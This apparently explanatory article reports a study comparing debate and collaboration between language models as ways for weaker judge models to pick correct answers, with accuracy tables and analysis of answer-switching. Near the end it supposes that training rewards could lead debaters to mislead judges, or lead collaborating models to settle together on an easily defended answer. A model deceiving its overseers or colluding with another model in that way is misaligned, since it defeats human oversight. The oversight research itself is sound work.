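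One question was which intermediate result is correct when making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6. In an ordinary debate, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds and never produced a calculation reaching 24 with all four numbers. The collaborative version lets a model in that position concede. The judge got this question right under both methods.

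The main experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got only about 20% right without help. The table gives average accuracy.

| Pair of models | Better model alone | Judge reads two separate arguments | Judge after debate | Judge after collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
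| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points overall, but most of the benefit came from the second pair. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges did better when the two models argued separately, without responding to each other. Always following the better model would also have beaten collaboration on average. However, when Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each model was right about half the time, collaboration still won in 11 of 12 combinations, and average accuracy was about 42% after debate and 59% after collaboration.

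Whether collaboration beat debate depended on the judge. For the first pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone on each set of questions. Collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict. Each average covers only three sets of questions, and the individual differences for this pair ranged from −6.8 to +15.9 points, so the small losses could be due to chance.

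Weak judges may have done better because they had little left to decide. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. About 41% of its verdicts were still wrong with the first pair and 32% with the second. In a committee of the whole, the members who work out a recommendation also vote on it, whereas here the final check was left to a model weaker than either of the two that had agreed.

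Letting debaters change sides helps only if the model with the right answer persuades the other. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, going from a wrong answer to the right one in 50% and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%. A debater assigned to the right answer cannot abandon it, so the judge at least hears the case for it.

The experiment also assumed that both models were honestly looking for the truth. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would be a problem for either method. They did not test either method for training models, where the reward for winning gives a debater an incentive to mislead. If training instead rewarded the models for agreeing, they could learn to settle on whatever answer was easiest to defend together.

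The comparison also does not test the main rule that a committee of the whole relaxes, the limit on how often members may speak, because both methods allowed five turns. The debaters had a limit of 150 words per argument, while the collaborating models wrote four to six steps of reasoning and a list of conflicts. The methods therefore differed in goal, format and freedom to switch sides, all at the same time. A debate with fixed sides in which each debater had to list the disputed steps would show how much of the improvement came from the list.
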